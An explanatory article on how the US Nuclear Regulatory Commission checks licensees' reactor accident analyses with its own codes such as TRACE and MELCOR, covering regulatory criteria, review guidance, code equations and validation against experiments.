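# How the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission checks reactor accident analyses with its own computer codes, and whether AI overseers could do the same

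## What a confirmatory analysis is and when the NRC runs one

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is the federal agency that licenses civilian nuclear reactors. A company that wants to build or run a reactor in the United States has to show the NRC, among other things, how the plant would behave in an accident. Testing this on a real plant would mean breaking a main cooling pipe at full power, so the company's engineers compute the accident instead. They describe the plant to a computer program (nuclear engineers say "code"), assume that a pipe breaks or a pump stops, and calculate how the pressure, water flow and fuel temperature change second by second. The NRC then has to decide whether to trust the result.

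NRC staff normally review a company's accident analysis by reading the company's documents and asking questions. Sometimes they also simulate the accident themselves, usually with codes that the NRC developed for its own use. The NRC calls this a confirmatory analysis.

### What the company has to show

A company asking for an approval is an applicant. Once it holds a licence, it is a licensee, and it returns to the NRC when it wants to make an important change, such as to the type of fuel or the power level. New reactors can be licensed in several ways. Under Part 50 of the NRC's regulations, the company gets a construction permit first and an operating licence later. Part 52 offers one combined licence for both, and the application can refer to a design that the NRC has already certified. Campbell (2026), in *Navigating Nuclear*, describes the newer Part 53 as a voluntary alternative, affirmed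 by the NRC on 25 March 2026, that relies more on the applicant's own estimate of accident probabilities.

The best-known requirement for accident calculations is section 50.46 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (10 CFR 50.46). It covers loss-of-coolant accidents, in which a reactor loses cooling water through a broken pipe. Fission stops quickly, but radioactive decay keeps heating the fuel. The fuel sits in thin zirconium-alloy tubes called cladding. If the cladding gets hot enough, it reacts with steam, which produces hydrogen and more heat and leaves the metal brittle. Emergency pumps and tanks must get water back into the core before too much of the cladding reacts.

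The limits are set out in *Acceptance criteria for emergency core cooling systems for light-water nuclear power reactors*, in the eCFR, the government's online edition of the regulations. The highest calculated cladding temperature must not exceed 2,200 °F (about 1,200 °C). Oxidation must not consume more than 17% of the cladding's thickness at any point, and the hydrogen produced must stay below 1% of what would form if all the cladding around the fuel reacted. The core must also keep a shape that water can cool, and it must stay cool over the long term. The company has to analyze enough pipe breaks, of different sizes and in different places, to be confident that it has found the worst one. The largest is a complete rupture of the biggest pipe, with water pouring out of both ends.

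The limit applies to a *calculated* temperature, so the company's method of calculation matters a great deal. The regulation requires an "acceptable evaluation model", which includes the computer programs, the assumptions, the input values and the procedure for using them. The company can use a realistic model if it compares the model with experiments, estimates its uncertainty, and shows a high probability that the plant stays within the limits. Alternatively, it can follow Appendix K, a set of deliberately pessimistic rules. According to the eCFR, under Appendix K the company must choose the distribution of power in the core that leads to the most severe result and start from the stage in the fuel's life that produces the hottest cladding.

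A company that later finds an error in its model must estimate the effect and report it to the NRC. If the error changes the peak temperature by more than 50 °F, a licensee must report it within 30 days and propose a schedule for a new analysis or other action. The eCFR text of 50.46 lets the NRC restrict a plant's operation if the submitted calculations do not meet the rule, but it does not require the agency to do any calculations itself.

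### How the staff review it

The staff begin a review by reading the application and comparing it with the regulations and the Standard Review Plan, the NRC's manual for its own reviewers. They may then hold an audit, in which they look at material the company has not formally submitted, such as calculation notebooks and the input files for its codes. When something is missing or inconsistent, they send a request for additional information, a formal written question that the company answers on the docket, the official record of the case. If they already understand a point and only need the company to confirm it, they can send a request for confirmatory information instead. This request involves no calculation, despite its name, and the NRC recommends it as the quicker and cheaper option.

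The NRC staff can also run their own calculations. *Independent Confirmatory Calculations*, an NRC web page last updated in June 2024, describes these as a tool the agency "may use" in safety reviews. According to the page, the staff can use them not only to check a result but also to vary the inputs, learn which ones affect the result most, and focus the rest of the review on those.

For certain applications, a second group also reviews the staff's work. This is the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS), a group of outside experts that Congress made statutory in 1957. It questions the staff and the company, then writes a letter advising the Commission, but it has no veto. ACRS's *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026) is a typical example. The committee supported a large package of rule changes "at a high level", warned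 that removing prescriptive requirements could introduce new safety vulnerabilities, and asked the staff to check the package for contradictions because they had written it so quickly.

The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026) reports a rule of 17 November 2026 that limits the ACRS to reviews the agency considers required by statute, and within those to "novel or noteworthy" safety issues. The rule takes effect on 1 February 2027 unless significant objections arrive first. The committee would no longer routinely review licence renewals and amendments, although the Commission could still request a particular review. The rule also ends the committee's three-yearly reviews of the NRC's safety research, which includes the development of the agency's codes, so the codes would lose one regular outside review.

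Opponents of a licence can ask for a hearing. *Navigating Nuclear* (National Law Review, 2026) summarises the rules for proceedings noticed from 3 December 2026. Under these rules, the most complex cases usually run on an 18-month schedule and most licence amendments on a 12-month one. Staff who want to build their own computer model of a plant would therefore have to decide early.

### What counts as a confirmatory analysis

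The most direct guidance on confirmatory analyses is the NRC's two-page leaflet for reviewers, *Confirmatory Analysis Job Aid* (2016), which defines them broadly. They include runs of an NRC code, calculations in Excel or MATLAB, and calculations by the agency's research office or a contractor. They also include studies of the applicant's input files, output files and executable codes to judge an unusual method. Staff also use the terms confirmatory calculations, independent evaluations, independent analyses and independent assessments.

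The term "confirmatory analysis" is more useful in a narrower sense, as a calculation by the NRC's staff or contractors that checks a result submitted by an applicant or licensee. In the strongest form, the staff use a different code and write their own input model, which is the description of the plant's pipes, volumes, valves and set points that a code needs to run. Several related activities can be confused with confirmatory analysis, but they catch different errors.

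If the staff rerun the applicant's own code on the applicant's own input, they can check whether the files produce the reported temperature and see how the result changes under different assumptions. But if the code contains a bad formula for the friction between steam and water, the rerun will use the same formula and the two results will still agree. An audit of the files can find a mistyped valve setting or a test the company left out, but it doesn't produce a second result to compare with the applicant's.

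Approving a method for general use is a separate process. A company can submit a report on its code and ask the NRC to accept it for a whole class of plants, within stated limits. Later applications then cite the approval. Approval means that engineers may use the method, but it does not show that the engineers at a particular plant used the right inputs and stayed inside the limits. A reviewer who sees an approved code in an application is naturally tempted not to check this.

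The check is not fully independent even when staff use a separate code and a separate input model. In the procedure the NRC describes, staff build their input model from design parameters in the application. If the application gives the wrong diameter for a pipe, both calculations will use it. Staff can therefore test the physics and the modelling choices much better than the facts about the plant.

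### The conditions in the 2016 job aid

According to the leaflet, staff conduct a confirmatory analysis when:

- the design has novel features, and the NRC has too little history of reviewing and approving such features;
- the company departs from a method that NRC guidance accepts, and its justification raises fundamental concerns;
- the staff find it necessary to confirm how the company predicts that some structure, system or component will respond to a postulated accident;
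- the staff find it necessary to confirm that the company conforms to NRC guidance and complies with the regulations.

The conditions about novelty and unusual methods rule out some cases, but the other two exclude hardly anything, since a reviewer could find it "necessary" to confirm almost any accident result. The main limit is approval by the branch chief, who supervises a group of technical reviewers. The chief should approve the need for the analysis, and also the reason why the staff could not rely on the application or why a calculation would be more effective than other kinds of review. A reviewer therefore has to justify running a calculation, but nobody has to justify skipping one.

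Several factors go into that case. One is margin, the distance between the company's result and the limit. A predicted cladding temperature of 1,500 °F leaves plenty of room for error, while 2,150 °F leaves very little. The staff also consider how important the equipment is to safety, how pessimistic the company's assumptions are, how well the staff understand where those assumptions come from, whether the NRC has approved the method, and what it decided about similar equipment before.

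Once they have approval, the staff should check only a sample of the company's cases. This keeps the work manageable, but the check will miss an error confined to a case outside the sample. The leaflet doesn't explain how to choose the sample, so the staff presumably have to rely on the same judgement about margin and novelty.

The staff should also use best-estimate models and assumptions, meaning the most realistic ones available, and avoid "overly conservative" ones. This is probably because if both analyses used pessimistic assumptions, nobody could tell whether a difference in their results came from the physics or from those assumptions.

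A company that follows Appendix K deliberately calculates a high temperature, so the staff's realistic figure should be lower. If the two figures match, the pessimistic assumptions may matter little in this accident, but it could also be that something in the company's model is lowering the temperature and using up the safety margin those assumptions are meant to provide. The staff therefore have to work out beforehand what difference to expect.

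Much of the leaflet is about when not to run an analysis. Staff should not run one in every case "simply for the sake of conservatism", nor merely because the Standard Review Plan seems to call for it. They should not recheck a parameter that the NRC has already approved for a similar design. A reviewer who already understands the models and assumptions behind the company's analysis should reconsider whether a calculation would add anything. This last piece of advice makes sense for limiting costs, but it relies on the reviewer's own belief that they understand the analysis, which is hard to test without a calculation.

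### Why the staff's number cannot carry the finding

The job aid's most important rule is that staff must not base a regulatory finding solely on their own calculation. If their result differs significantly from the company's, they must send a request for additional information, and the company must resolve the discrepancy and put the relevant facts on the docket. The conclusion then rests only on docketed information from the company. The staff's own run provides insight and, in the NRC's phrase, "additional confidence".

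The leaflet gives no reason for this, but it is consistent with 50.46, which makes the company responsible for the calculations. It also makes practical sense, because the company knows the plant better than the staff do, and the mistake may well be in the staff's model.

In a hypothetical example of this rule, a company applies to run a water-cooled reactor with a new kind of emergency injection tank. Following Appendix K, it reports a peak cladding temperature of 1,960 °F for the largest pipe break and 1,870 °F for a medium-sized one. Because the tank is new and its timing matters more in the medium break, a reviewer asks to check both cases, and the branch chief agrees.

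The staff build an input model from the dimensions in the application and run an NRC code. For the largest break they get 1,790 °F, well below the company's figure, as they would expect from realistic assumptions. For the medium break they get 2,090 °F, which is 220 °F above the company's figure, even though that figure should have been pessimistic. They first check their own model and find no errors. They then compare the timing of the two runs and find that the tank starts to deliver water eight seconds later in the NRC run.

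At this point the staff cannot refuse the application because of the 2,090 °F figure, or approve it just because that figure is still under the limit. They write to the company and ask it to justify the flow resistance it assumed in the line from the tank.

The company may answer that it has since widened the line and the drawing in the application is out of date. It submits the new drawing, the staff correct their model, and the model no longer shows the late delivery. The staff then cite the company's analysis and the new drawing in their finding. Alternatively, the company may discover that it entered the resistance wrongly. It corrects the input, reruns the case and gets 2,110 °F. The plant still passes, though with a margin of 90 °F instead of 240 °F, and the staff cite the corrected analysis. If the new figure had been 2,230 °F, the company would have had to change the design or how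 it planned to run the plant.

The staff's figure of 2,090 °F does not decide the matter in any of these outcomes. It led the staff to ask a precise question that they probably would not have reached by reading alone. But the procedure is only as good as the staff's judgement of the reply. The company might send a plausible paragraph about flow resistance with no new analysis, and someone on the staff would have to decide whether that is enough.

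### Whether the guidance still applies

As of 2026, it is not entirely clear whether the job aid still applies. The NRC appears neither to have withdrawn it nor to have replaced it, but the office that issued it, the Office of New Reactors, no longer exists, and the NRC now has a "newly formed Office of Advanced Reactors". In May 2025, President Trump also ordered the agency, through Executive Order 14300, to revise its regulations and guidance documents wholesale. The job aid was never binding on anyone outside the agency. It is best taken as the clearest written account of how the staff were supposed to decide, and as a probable but unconfirmed guide to how they decide now.

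In July 2026 the NRC published *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, a proposed rule that would keep 50.46 and add a voluntary alternative, 50.46a. The alternative would divide pipe breaks by size. The dividing line would start at the break size that experts expect about once in 100,000 years of reactor operation and be adjusted upward for uncertainty. For larger breaks, the company would still have to show that the plant can cope, but it could use best-estimate analysis and count on equipment that does not meet the highest safety grade. The staff's realistic runs would then be much easier to compare with the company's, but the company's figure would include less margin for errors in either side's physics.

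The proposal would also let licensees make changes to their calculation methods without the NRC review that such changes now need, provided that they adopt an acceptable programme for testing their models and quantifying the uncertainty. The staff would then review fewer methods and have fewer occasions to ask for a confirmatory run. In Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, NRC chairman Ho Nieh said the Commission would review a final version around the end of 2026 or early 2027.

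The agency insists that it will keep reviewing applications independently. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule* reports that it repeated this when it finalised a separate rule on reusing test data from other government departments. But an independent review can consist entirely of reading. FedScoop also quotes NRC commissioner Bradley Crowell, who told a congressional hearing in May that the people the agency had lost were "the very senior, most experienced folks". Using the job aid requires such people at nearly every step, from the reviewer's judgement of what is novel to the branch chief's decision.

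### The codes

No single program covers a whole accident, so the NRC keeps many. Its *Computer Codes* lists several dozen, many for special purposes such as calculating radiation doses from uranium mills. Six matter most for reactor accidents. TRACE is the system code, which means it calculates flow, heat and pressure throughout the cooling system. The NRC calls it its flagship and built it to replace three older codes. MELCOR models severe accidents, in which the fuel is badly damaged or melts.

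| Code | What it computes | Where the results go |
|---|---|---|
| SCALE | Heat from radioactive decay, the amounts of radioactive material in the fuel, and simplified data on how neutrons behave in the core; also shielding and the risk of an unintended chain reaction | Neutron data to PARCS; decay heat and material amounts to the fuel, cooling and severe accident calculations |
| PARCS | Reactor power at each point in the core as time passes | To TRACE, which has PARCS built in |
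| FAST | Temperature, pressure and deformation of fuel and cladding, in normal operation and in fast changes | Starting conditions for TRACE |
| TRACE | Flow, pressure and heat in the cooling system, including cladding temperature in a loss-of-coolant accident | To the reviewer, for comparison with limits such as 2,200 °F |
| MELCOR | The course of a severe accident and the radioactive material it releases | To SNAP/RADTRAD |
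| SNAP/RADTRAD | Radiation doses at the site boundary, in the surrounding zone and in the control room | To the reviewer, for comparison with dose limits |

An error in one code can carry into the next. If SCALE gives too little decay heat, TRACE will compute cladding that is too cool, even if it models steam and water well. New fuels are the hardest case for these linked codes. Several companies are developing accident-tolerant fuels, with coated or entirely different cladding, and the NRC expects the codes that model them to be based on fewer measurements than exist for present fuel. It concludes that its ability to run confirmatory calculations will be "critical" to confidence in its reviews of these fuels. But the staff's codes need measurements of the new materials as much as the companies' codes do, and the NRC is getting some of those measurements from the fuel vendors.

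## How TRACE and MELCOR compute an accident

### An estimate by hand

An engineer can answer some accident questions without a code. Suppose operators shut down a reactor that was producing 3,000 MW of heat, and it loses its cooling water supply an hour later. The vessel holds 100 tonnes of boiling water at 7 MPa (about 70 times atmospheric pressure), a typical pressure for a boiling water reactor. How long will the water last?

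The Way-Wigner formula, an approximation from the 1940s, gives the heat from radioactive decay, $P$, as a share of the reactor's power before shutdown, $P_0$:

$$\frac{P}{P_0} = 0.0622\left[t^{-0.2} - (t+T)^{-0.2}\right]$$

Here $t$ is the time since shutdown and $T$ is the time the reactor ran beforehand, both in seconds. One hour after shutdown, following a year of operation, the result is about 1%, or 30 MW. At 7 MPa, it takes about 1.5 MJ to turn a kilogram of boiling water into steam, so 30 MW boils away about 20 kg a second. At that rate, the 100 tonnes last about 5,000 seconds, or a little over 80 minutes.

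Some refinements to the 80-minute estimate are easy. Decay power keeps falling while the water boils, and allowing for this raises the time to about 94 minutes. If the water starts at 200 °C instead of its boiling point of 286 °C, warming it up takes about another 20 minutes. At 15.5 MPa, the normal pressure in a pressurised water reactor, a kilogram of water needs less than 1 MJ to boil, so the original estimate falls to under an hour.

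The calculation also requires the pressure, which depends on how much steam the core produces and how much escapes through valves or a broken pipe. Both of those depend in turn on the pressure. A break can also release liquid water along with the steam, which empties the vessel much faster than boiling alone would.

The fuel can also start to overheat well before the last water is gone, because its upper end is uncovered first. The timing depends on the void fraction, which is steam's share of the volume of the boiling mixture. At a void fraction of 40%, water that would be 2 metres deep without bubbles reaches a height of 3.3 metres. Fuel rods are typically a little under 4 metres long. The void fraction depends on how quickly the bubbles escape upwards, which depends on the friction between steam and water. TRACE has to calculate all of this together, at many places in the plant.

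### TRACE: volumes and equations

A TRACE user builds the plant from ready-made components, such as PIPE, PUMP, VALVE and VESSEL, and divides each into cells. Each cell has a single pressure, void fraction, liquid temperature and gas temperature, and the code computes velocities at the faces between cells. TRACE models pipes in one dimension, following the centreline even around bends, and can model the reactor vessel in three. Separate components model how fuel rods and metal walls conduct heat and pass it to the fluid.

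Steam and water usually move at different speeds, and during an accident they can have different temperatures, so TRACE keeps separate accounts for each. The NRC's *TRACE V5.0 Theory Manual* sets out six equations for this, a pair each for mass, momentum and energy. In what follows, $\alpha$ is the void fraction, $\rho$ density and $V$ velocity, and the subscripts $l$ and $g$ stand for liquid and gas. The mass equations are:

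$$\frac{\partial[(1-\alpha)\rho_l]}{\partial t} + \nabla\cdot[(1-\alpha)\rho_l V_l] = -\Gamma$$

$$\frac{\partial(\alpha\rho_g)}{\partial t} + \nabla\cdot(\alpha\rho_g V_g) = \Gamma$$

The first term is the change in the mass stored at a place, and the second is the net flow out of it. $\Gamma$ is the rate at which liquid turns into gas, so it appears as a loss in the liquid equation and a gain in the gas equation. When steam condenses, $\Gamma$ is negative.

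The momentum equations apply Newton's second law to each fluid:

$$\frac{\partial[(1-\alpha)\rho_l V_l]}{\partial t} + \nabla\cdot[(1-\alpha)\rho_l V_l V_l] + (1-\alpha)\nabla P = f_i + f_{wl} + (1-\alpha)\rho_l g - \Gamma V_i$$

$$\frac{\partial(\alpha\rho_g V_g)}{\partial t} + \nabla\cdot(\alpha\rho_g V_g V_g) + \alpha\nabla P = -f_i + f_{wg} + \alpha\rho_g g + \Gamma V_i$$

Pressure differences ($\nabla P$), gravity ($g$) and friction with the walls ($f_{wl}$ and $f_{wg}$) drive or slow each fluid. The term $f_i$ is the drag of the gas on the liquid, and it has the opposite sign in the gas equation because the liquid exerts an equal and opposite force on the gas. The last term is the momentum that water carries with it as it boils, at the velocity $V_i$ of the boundary between liquid and gas.

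The energy equations are longer, but the accounting is the same:

$$\frac{\partial[(1-\alpha)\rho_l(e_l+\tfrac{1}{2}V_l^2)]}{\partial t} + \nabla\cdot\left[(1-\alpha)\rho_l\left(e_l+\tfrac{P}{\rho_l}+\tfrac{1}{2}V_l^2\right)V_l\right] = q_{il}+q_{wl}+q_{dl}+(1-\alpha)\rho_l\, g\cdot V_l-\Gamma h'_l+(f_i+f_{wl})\cdot V_l$$

$$\frac{\partial[\alpha\rho_g(e_g+\tfrac{1}{2}V_g^2)]}{\partial t} + \nabla\cdot\left[\alpha\rho_g\left(e_g+\tfrac{P}{\rho_g}+\tfrac{1}{2}V_g^2\right)V_g\right] = q_{ig}+q_{wg}+q_{dg}+\alpha\rho_g\, g\cdot V_g+\Gamma h'_v+(-f_i+f_{wg})\cdot V_g$$

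The internal energy $e$ rises with temperature. Heat arrives from the boundary between liquid and gas ($q_i$), from walls and fuel rods ($q_w$), and directly from radiation ($q_d$). The terms with $h'$ are the energy water carries with it when it boils or condenses, and the remaining terms are the work done by gravity and friction.

In a pipe, this gives six equations for six unknowns: one pressure, one void fraction, two velocities and two temperatures. The densities and energies come from tables of water properties. Users can add equations for other gases, such as nitrogen from the emergency water tanks, and for boron dissolved in the water.

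### What the equations leave open

The equations contain a term for the drag between steam and water, but they don't determine how large it is. The same is true of wall friction and of most of the heat flows. TRACE gives these terms simple forms, such as

$$f_i = C_i\,(V_g-V_l)\,|V_g-V_l| \qquad\text{and}\qquad q_{wl} = h_{wl}\,a_w\,(T_w-T_l)$$

where $a_w$ is the heated wall area per unit of fluid volume and $T_w$ the wall temperature. The drag coefficient $C_i$ and the heat transfer coefficient $h_{wl}$ have to come from closure correlations, which are formulas fitted to experiments.

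The drag on bubbles shows how this works. When bubbles rise steadily through water, buoyancy balances drag, which gives

$$C_i = \frac{\alpha(1-\alpha)\,g\,\Delta\rho}{V_r^2}$$

with $\Delta\rho$ the difference in density and $V_r$ the speed of the steam relative to the water. Experimenters measure the void fraction at known flows of steam and water and derive a formula for the relative speed from it, and the code turns this speed into a drag coefficient. A relative speed that is 10% too high makes the coefficient 17% too low.

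Small bubbles, large bubbles as wide as the pipe, and a film of water around a core of steam all have different drag, so TRACE needs several correlations and rules for moving between them. In experiments with air and water, small bubbles gave way to large ones at void fractions between 20% and 30%, and the developers fitted a straight-line transition. But in boiling water, the large-bubble correlation fitted the data better at a void fraction of about 10%, so the developers made the transition shift down to between 0% and 10% as the water comes within five degrees of boiling. In the manual, the NRC calls this solution "ad hoc" and recommends re-examining it as the drag models improve.

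The formula may still be good, but correlations like it involve a lot of judgement about which data to fit and how to join the pieces, whereas the conservation equations follow from undisputed physics. Most of the correlations also come from experiments under steady conditions. TRACE applies them to each instant of an accident as if the flow had had time to settle, an assumption that is least convincing when conditions change quickly.

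### Moving forward in time

TRACE starts from the state of the plant at one moment and calculates the state a short time later, then repeats this until the accident is over. The simplest way is to compute every change from values already known. This becomes unstable if a pressure wave can cross more than about one cell in a single step, so the step must satisfy roughly

$$\Delta t \le \frac{\Delta x}{|V|+c}$$

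where $\Delta x$ is the length of the cell and $c$ the speed of sound. With cells half a metre long and sound travelling at 1,000 metres a second, each step could last only half a millisecond. The 80-minute boil-off would take nearly ten million of them.

TRACE avoids this by using the new, still unknown pressures and velocities in the terms that carry pressure waves. It then has to solve for all the cells together by repeated approximation, but only the fluid's speed limits the time step. At 5 metres a second, the same cell allows a step of a tenth of a second. The code's default method adds a further stabilising calculation and can exceed even that limit, which makes simulations of slow accidents run ten to a hundred times faster. However, this method blurs sharp changes, such as the edge of a slug of cold water moving down a pipe. The NRC manual recommends the slower method for power oscillations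 in boiling water reactors.

Sometimes the repeated approximation does not converge on an answer. TRACE used to go back one time step, halve it and try again, but this often failed. *Development, Validation and Assessment of the TRACE Thermal-Hydraulics Systems Code*, a 2015 paper by Bajorek, Bernard and colleagues at the NRC, describes a better procedure, in which the code goes back several seconds to a saved point before shortening the step. Analysts no longer had to choose tiny steps as a precaution, so models of two test facilities ran roughly ten times faster.

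The calculation also needs the reactor's power. TRACE has a simple model in which power rises and falls in the same proportion throughout the core. This fails when one region behaves differently, for instance when a control rod shoots out of the core. In such cases, the user couples TRACE to PARCS. TRACE passes on the temperature of the fuel and the temperature and density of the water. PARCS calculates how the neutrons respond and returns the power at each place, which TRACE uses to calculate the fuel's heating in its next step.

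TRACE can't model some flows accurately, however small the cells are. It leaves out the friction between neighbouring streams of fluid, so it can't reproduce how water circulates in a large open pool. According to the NRC manual, it also can't accurately calculate the details of steam condensing on the water surface in the core makeup tank of the AP1000, a Westinghouse reactor that relies on gravity for much of its emergency cooling. This is a problem because unusual safety equipment is one of the main reasons for running a confirmatory analysis.

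### MELCOR: when the fuel melts

TRACE can calculate that the cladding is dangerously hot, but it does not follow the fuel as it melts and moves. MELCOR, which Sandia National Laboratories develops for the NRC, covers the whole sequence from the loss of cooling, through the melting of the fuel, to the release of radioactive material outside the building. Analysts usually divide the plant into far fewer, larger volumes for MELCOR than for TRACE. One MELCOR volume might be an entire room of the containment, the strong building around the reactor. Because it calculates the flow in less detail, MELCOR can cover hours or days of an accident.

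The MELCOR Development Team's *MELCOR Overview* describes a program divided into "packages", each of which handles one group of processes and exchanges results with the others. In the boil-off accident, they would work together roughly as follows.

One MELCOR package supplies the decay heat. The NRC explains in the package's guide that following every chain of radioactive decay would take too much computing, so MELCOR looks up the heat in tables for each class of radioactive material. The tables come from earlier runs of ORIGEN, a program that tracks the composition of nuclear fuel. Since each class has its own table, MELCOR can move the heat with the material when it escapes from the fuel. The Way-Wigner formula doesn't allow this, because it gives only a total for the core.

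Another package calculates how much water and steam each volume holds. As the water level falls, a third, the core package, computes the temperatures of the exposed fuel and cladding. The zirconium in the cladding begins to react with steam:

$$\mathrm{Zr} + 2\,\mathrm{H_2O} \rightarrow \mathrm{ZrO_2} + 2\,\mathrm{H_2}$$

The reaction releases roughly 6 MJ for each kilogram of zirconium. If 5 kg reacts each second, it produces as much heat as the radioactive decay in the example. The reaction also speeds up as the metal gets hotter, so it can raise the temperature very fast until it runs short of steam or fresh metal.

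Metal that has not yet oxidised melts at about 1,850 °C. It runs down the rods, freezes where they are cooler, and can block the channels between them. Later the fuel itself collapses and falls into the bottom of the vessel. The core package calculates how this debris heats the steel and when the vessel fails, then moves the debris into the space below. The NRC's manual for the package also describes a more detailed alternative model for the bottom of the vessel. Other packages calculate how the debris erodes the concrete floor and whether the hydrogen burns.

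Meanwhile, the radionuclide package tracks radioactive vapours and tiny airborne particles. Some settle on pipes and floors, and some leak out of the building. The final result is the source term, which is how much of each material escapes and when.

Each stage sets the starting point for the next. If the model blocks the flow channels too early, less steam reaches the upper rods, less hydrogen forms, and the debris reaches the bottom of the vessel at a different time and temperature. Nobody can melt a full-size core to check the sequence, so the only full-size evidence for water-cooled reactors comes from accidents such as Three Mile Island and Fukushima, where the instruments recorded only part of what happened. The NRC therefore uses MELCOR both to estimate source terms and to study their uncertainty, and it makes little sense to quote a single result without that uncertainty.

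### Testing the codes against experiments

Developers first have to show that a code solves its equations correctly, which Bajorek and colleagues call verification. For TRACE, this includes more than 2,500 automatic test cases, which the developers rerun when they change the code. They also compare TRACE with problems that have exact solutions. In one, heat flows through a rod whose centre should reach 1,039.8 K, and the NRC reports that TRACE calculated 1,038.3 K. The 1.5 K error suggests that TRACE solves the equations accurately, but a code can do that and still contain a poor formula for drag.

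Validation compares the code's results with measurements. In a separate-effects test, experimenters isolate one process. At Marviken in Sweden, for example, they let a large pressure vessel empty through a nozzle to measure how fast steam and water escape from a break. An integral test uses a scaled-down version of a complete cooling system, usually with electric heaters in place of nuclear fuel, to find out how the processes interact. The basic TRACE assessment that Bajorek and colleagues describe includes nearly 300 simulations of these two kinds of test, and the integral tests come from ten facilities.

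Analysts need both separate-effects and integral tests. A code that predicts too much water escaping through the break and too little boiling in the core might still predict the right water level in an integral test, because the two errors offset each other. Separate-effects tests can expose those errors, but they can't show whether the code correctly handles a pump, a steam generator and a half-empty core at the same time.

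The results then have to hold for a plant many times the size of the test rig. The NRC uses a procedure called Code Scaling, Applicability and Uncertainty (CSAU) to assess whether the code can scale up what happened in small facilities, whether it suits the particular accident and plant, and how uncertain its main results are. Specialists first list the physical processes in the accident and rank them by importance, and analysts then look for tests that cover each important one.

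Bajorek and colleagues' tables for large and small pipe breaks list no test of fuel rod oxidation or decay heat, perhaps because so many of the rigs use electric heaters. The table for boiling water reactors lists no test of how steam and water separate at a T-junction and how this affects the flow from a break. Other data may fill some of these gaps, but 300 simulations do not mean that TRACE has passed a test of everything that matters.

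Void fraction is one of the most useful quantities to check, because it depends directly on the drag correlations. The Japanese organisation NUPEC measured it in full-size, electrically heated copies of boiling water reactor fuel, in the BWR Full-size Fine-mesh Bundle Test (BFBT) series. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (2005) turned the data into an international benchmark. The benchmark includes the average void fraction in each gap between neighbouring rods, as well as images of how steam is distributed within the gap. A second part covers critical power, the power at which the liquid film on the rods dries out and the rods' temperature jumps.

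In *Validation of the CHAN-Component in TRACE Using BWR Full-Size Fine-Mesh Bundle Tests*, Tietsch used both kinds of data to test the TRACE component that represents a fuel channel. The measurements distinguish details as small as 0.3 mm, but TRACE calculates only one average for each cell. Much of the detail therefore helps to establish a reliable average but can't test how TRACE predicts variation within a cell, because TRACE doesn't calculate it. In another study that the NRC published, analysts coupled TRACE to two statistical programs to see how uncertain inputs affected its predictions of pressure drop, void fraction and critical power in the BFBT tests.

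The same data have been hard to match with other codes too. Leung and Novog (2009), in *Evaluation of ASSERT-PV V3R1 Void Fraction Predictions Against the OECD/NEA BFBT Benchmark*, tested a Canadian code that calculates the flow between individual rods. Across 84 tests, only 45.2% of its results fell within the experimental error.

Other researchers have tested TRACE on similar bundles. Yang, Hibiki and Ishii checked its formulas for drag and pressure drop against measurements of air and water flowing through an unheated bundle of 64 rods. *Application of the Modular Bayesian Approach for Inverse Uncertainty Quantification* (Wang, 2024) used TRACE to simulate 74 tests of a heated bundle from PSBT, NUPEC's companion series for pressurised water reactors. The results agreed reasonably well with the measurements overall, but TRACE tended to predict too little steam at the highest of the three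 measuring points. The measurements were uncertain by 4% void, so even a perfect code would not have matched them exactly.

Such an error can make an accident calculation too optimistic in one respect and too pessimistic in another. If a code calculates 42% steam where there is really 50%, it puts about a sixth too much water at that spot, which can seem optimistic. For a given amount of water in the vessel, however, less steam also means a lower mixture level, so the calculated level would drop below the top of the fuel too early. An analyst therefore can't simply label the error as safe or unsafe and add a margin.

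Many published comparisons stop at a graph of predictions against measurements. Xie, Alsafadi and Wu (2021), in *Towards Improving the Predictive Capability of Computer Simulations*, object that researchers often declare a model validated because the points look close enough to the diagonal. This is subjective, and it tells the next user little about how large the error will be in a plant where there are no measurements. They write the problem as

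$$y^E = y^M + \delta + \epsilon$$

where $y^E$ is the measurement, $y^M$ the model's prediction, $\epsilon$ the measurement error and $\delta$ the model's bias, the part that remains even when every adjustable number in the model has its best value. A proper validation has to estimate $\delta$ and say how it varies with the conditions.

Comparisons with experiments lead to improvements in the codes. In *TRACE Assessment of the ACHILLES ISP-25 Reflood Transient*, Neykov, Palazov and colleagues simulated water returning to a hot rod bundle. The calculated rod temperatures in the upper part of the bundle differed considerably from the measurements, partly, they thought, because TRACE had no model for spacer grids, the metal frames that hold fuel rods apart and disturb the flow. A later version of TRACE has such a model, and the NRC's *TRACE Assessment for Effect of Spacer Grid in RBHT Reflood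 Heat Transfer* tests it against another set of experiments.

### Why two competent teams get different answers

Two equally proficient users can model the same plant with the same version of TRACE and get different results because they choose different options, all of which the code allows. Bajorek and colleagues call this the "User Effect" and count it as an important part of the code's uncertainty.

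The most obvious choice is how to divide the system into volumes, or cells. A large cell averages hot and cold water together, while smaller cells preserve the difference but take longer to run. The results are not guaranteed to converge as the cells shrink. The NRC acknowledges in its manual that the six equations are "formally ill-posed", which means that on their own they can let tiny disturbances grow without limit. In practice, drag and the blurring from reasonably sized cells keep the calculation stable. A sensible team therefore tries several cell sizes, as Yang and colleagues did, but another may still settle on a different size.

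The choice of component can matter too. Neykov and colleagues built two models of their experiment that differed only in whether a PIPE or a VESSEL represented the rod bundle. In the version of the code that the manual describes, the core region of a VESSEL uses a drag correlation made for rod bundles, because the pipe formulas in an earlier code had consistently predicted too much steam in reactor cores. Choosing a component may therefore mean choosing a drag correlation. The manual also describes several correlations for the point at which a heated surface dries out, and the choice among them can change when the cladding temperature starts to climb.

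Users also supply some of the physics themselves. TRACE can't resolve the eddies behind a valve or a sudden widening, so the user enters a loss coefficient $K$ for the pressure lost there:

$$\Delta P = K\,\frac{\rho V^2}{2}$$

Suppose gravity alone drives water from a tank into the reactor, and this loss accounts for nearly all the resistance in the line. A team that uses a $K$ 20% higher than another team's will calculate about 9% less flow, and both teams may be able to defend their values from the same handbook. The hypothetical injection tank in the previous section is an example.

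In 2015 the NRC was writing guidelines that would have users divide a plant and choose options in the same way as in the models used for validation. This is sensible, because an error measured with one set of choices is a poor guide to the error in a model built with another. Consistent choices also help in a confirmatory analysis. If the staff's result differs from the company's by 150 °F, the staff have to find out whether the cause is a mistake, a different correlation or different modelling habits, which is much easier when they can account for their own choices.

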